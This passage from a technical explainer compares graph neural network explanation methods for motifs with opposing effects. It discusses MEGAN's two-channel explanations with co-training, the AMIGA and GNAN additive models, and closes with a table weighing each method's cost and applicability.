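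The running example shows how rough this is. With a reference of 0, the importances in the positive channel should add up to 3 for a graph with only red, and those in the negative channel should add up to 2 for a graph with only blue. A graph with both motifs has a target of 1, so co-training pushes the positive total toward 1 and doesn't constrain the negative channel. If red gets the same importance in both kinds of graph and they are equally common, the best compromise is 2. Each motif still appears in the correct channel, but its importance doesn't equal its contribution to the score.

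On RbMotifs, the two-channel model trained with co-training and without reference explanations reached a node AUC of 0.94 and an edge AUC of 0.85, averaged over 25 runs. The unsupervised single-channel model reached 0.82 and 0.79. When Teufel and colleagues trained the two-channel model on reference explanations instead of using co-training, both AUCs were 0.99. The improvement over the single-channel model could come from the second channel, co-training or both, because the published comparison has no unsupervised two-channel model without co-training.

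Fidelity\* measures whether the output moves in the expected direction when one channel at a time is suppressed. It was 2.06 with co-training and 2.11 with reference explanations. This check is necessary when using MEGAN because Teufel and colleagues occasionally saw "explanation leakage", where a motif also appears faintly in the wrong channel, and "explanation flipping", where an unlucky start to training makes the channels swap roles. A full flip is easy to spot because it makes Fidelity\* negative, but leakage is harder to notice because it may only lower the score.

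Co-training also favours tasks that amount to counting subgraphs. Solubility fits this reasonably well, because each group raises or lowers it. A task in which one motif cancels the effect of another doesn't fit, because the second motif's importance depends on whether the first is present. On movie reviews, for example, MEGAN put "bad" in the negative channel and "breathtaking" in the positive one, but it couldn't handle negation or sarcasm, which reverse the meaning of other words.

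The channels can be useful where chemists have little intuition. Teufel and colleagues trained MEGAN on about half a million molecules to predict an energy gap that matters for OLED displays. It marked carbonyl groups as lowering the gap and conjugated bridges as raising it, which agrees with hypotheses from an earlier decision-tree study. It also marked new candidates, including silane groups, as raising the gap. Experiments would have to confirm these hypotheses.

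MEGAN's most important limitation is that it replaces the model, so it cannot explain a GATv2 network that a laboratory has already trained and tested. One could train a MEGAN model to imitate that network's outputs, but two networks can agree on every output in a dataset and still use different rules. Even in a MEGAN model, a node with an importance of 0 can still influence the prediction through its neighbours, because the masks act only at pooling, after message passing has mixed the node vectors.

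### Additive models

An additive model avoids that last problem because its prediction is a sum of separate terms, which the user can read directly. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, present AMIGA, which computes

$$s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_v \big[F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\big].$$

Here $x_v$ contains a node's features and $c_v$ measures how often the node takes part in each of a set of small motifs. AMIGA chooses as motifs the shapes that occur more often in the training data than in randomly rewired graphs. $F$ is the effect of the features, $S$ is the effect of the motifs, and the product $AB$ is the effect of having certain features within a certain motif. Every term can be negative.

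In RbMotifs, the product would represent opposing motifs. AMIGA's motifs are shapes without colours, so a red triangle and a blue triangle count as the same motif. But if $A$ is positive for red and negative for blue, the triangle raises the score for one colour and lowers it for the other.

One of the team's experiments tests something close to this, using 2,000 randomly generated graphs in which a triangle raised or lowered the target depending on a feature of its nodes. The team gave AMIGA the relevant shapes but only one target value per graph. AMIGA recovered the sign-changing effect with a typical error of 0.065 per node, when the effect could approach 3 in either direction. This is better evidence of handling opposing patterns than most post-hoc methods have, although the graphs were small and AMIGA didn't have to find the shapes itself.

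Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also show how the terms add up for a real molecule. A positive score means "mutagenic". The features contributed −0.70, the motifs +0.12 and the interactions −2.25. With the constant of 0.67, the score was −2.16. The motif total is small because positive and negative contributions largely cancelled. AMIGA lists these contributions separately, so the user can see the cancellation.

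Earlier additive models were less suited to showing both patterns. GNAN, which AMIGA builds on, defines a node's relevance as a weighted sum over all nodes, with weights that depend on distance. Opposing contributions from neighbouring nodes therefore partly cancel. For example, if two neighbours contribute +3 and −2 and each also receives half of the other's contribution, their relevances become +2 and −0.5. AMIGA instead assigns each term only to the node that produced it.

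AMIGA is less accurate than ordinary GNNs. On Mutagenicity, it reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.87 for the best ordinary GNN. On Crippen, a molecular regression dataset, its average error was 0.46 against 0.18, and on one of the quantum chemistry tasks its error was more than seven times as high. MEGAN matched the GATv2 network on solubility, but it sends its pooled vectors through another learned function, so its importances don't add up to the prediction as AMIGA's terms do.

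Part of AMIGA's loss of accuracy may arise because each node's term depends on the node's own features and the shapes around it, but not on its neighbours' features. If the features encode only the element, two oxygen atoms in the same position within the same shape get the same value, even if one is next to a nitrogen atom and the other is next to a carbon atom. An ordinary GNN can distinguish them after one layer.

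### Choosing a method

For an existing model and a short list of suspected motifs, I would start with GraphSHAP or delete each motif in turn, since both need only the model's outputs. If nobody knows which motifs to suspect, I would use MAGE, then delete the motifs it finds to confirm the sign of each one's effect. MEGAN and AMIGA are options for someone who hasn't yet chosen a model.

| Method | Shows opposing motifs? | Keeps their sign? | Works on an existing model? | Cost |
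|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edge gradients | Yes, unless the motif's effect is saturated | Yes, but it can be wrong in non-linear networks | Yes, with access to gradients | One backward pass |
| Deleting whole motifs | Yes, if the user names them and no other motif masks their effect | Yes | Yes | One extra run per motif |
| GNNExplainer on both classes | Yes for single edges in a linear network; untested for motifs | Yes, but not their size | Yes, with access to gradients | Two optimisations per graph |
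| GraphSHAP | Yes, if the user lists them | Yes | Yes | $2^m$ runs for $m$ motifs, or about $2m$ for an approximation |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Yes, by adding up node values | Yes | Only with linear pooling and a linear output layer | 7,693 runs for one 30-atom molecule |
| MAGE | Yes in one published example | Yes | Yes | About 2,000 to 3,000 runs on text datasets |
| sGNN-LRP | In principle, if the user names them | Yes, if $\gamma$ is small | Yes for GIN and GCN, with access to internals | One backward pass per motif |
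| APEX | In principle, by adding up node values | Yes | No, needs PolyGIN | A new model, then eight gradient evaluations with four blocks |
| MEGAN | Yes, tested on RbMotifs | Yes, after a Fidelity\* check | No | A new model |
| AMIGA | Yes for a sign-changing triangle effect | Yes | No | A new model, often less accurate |
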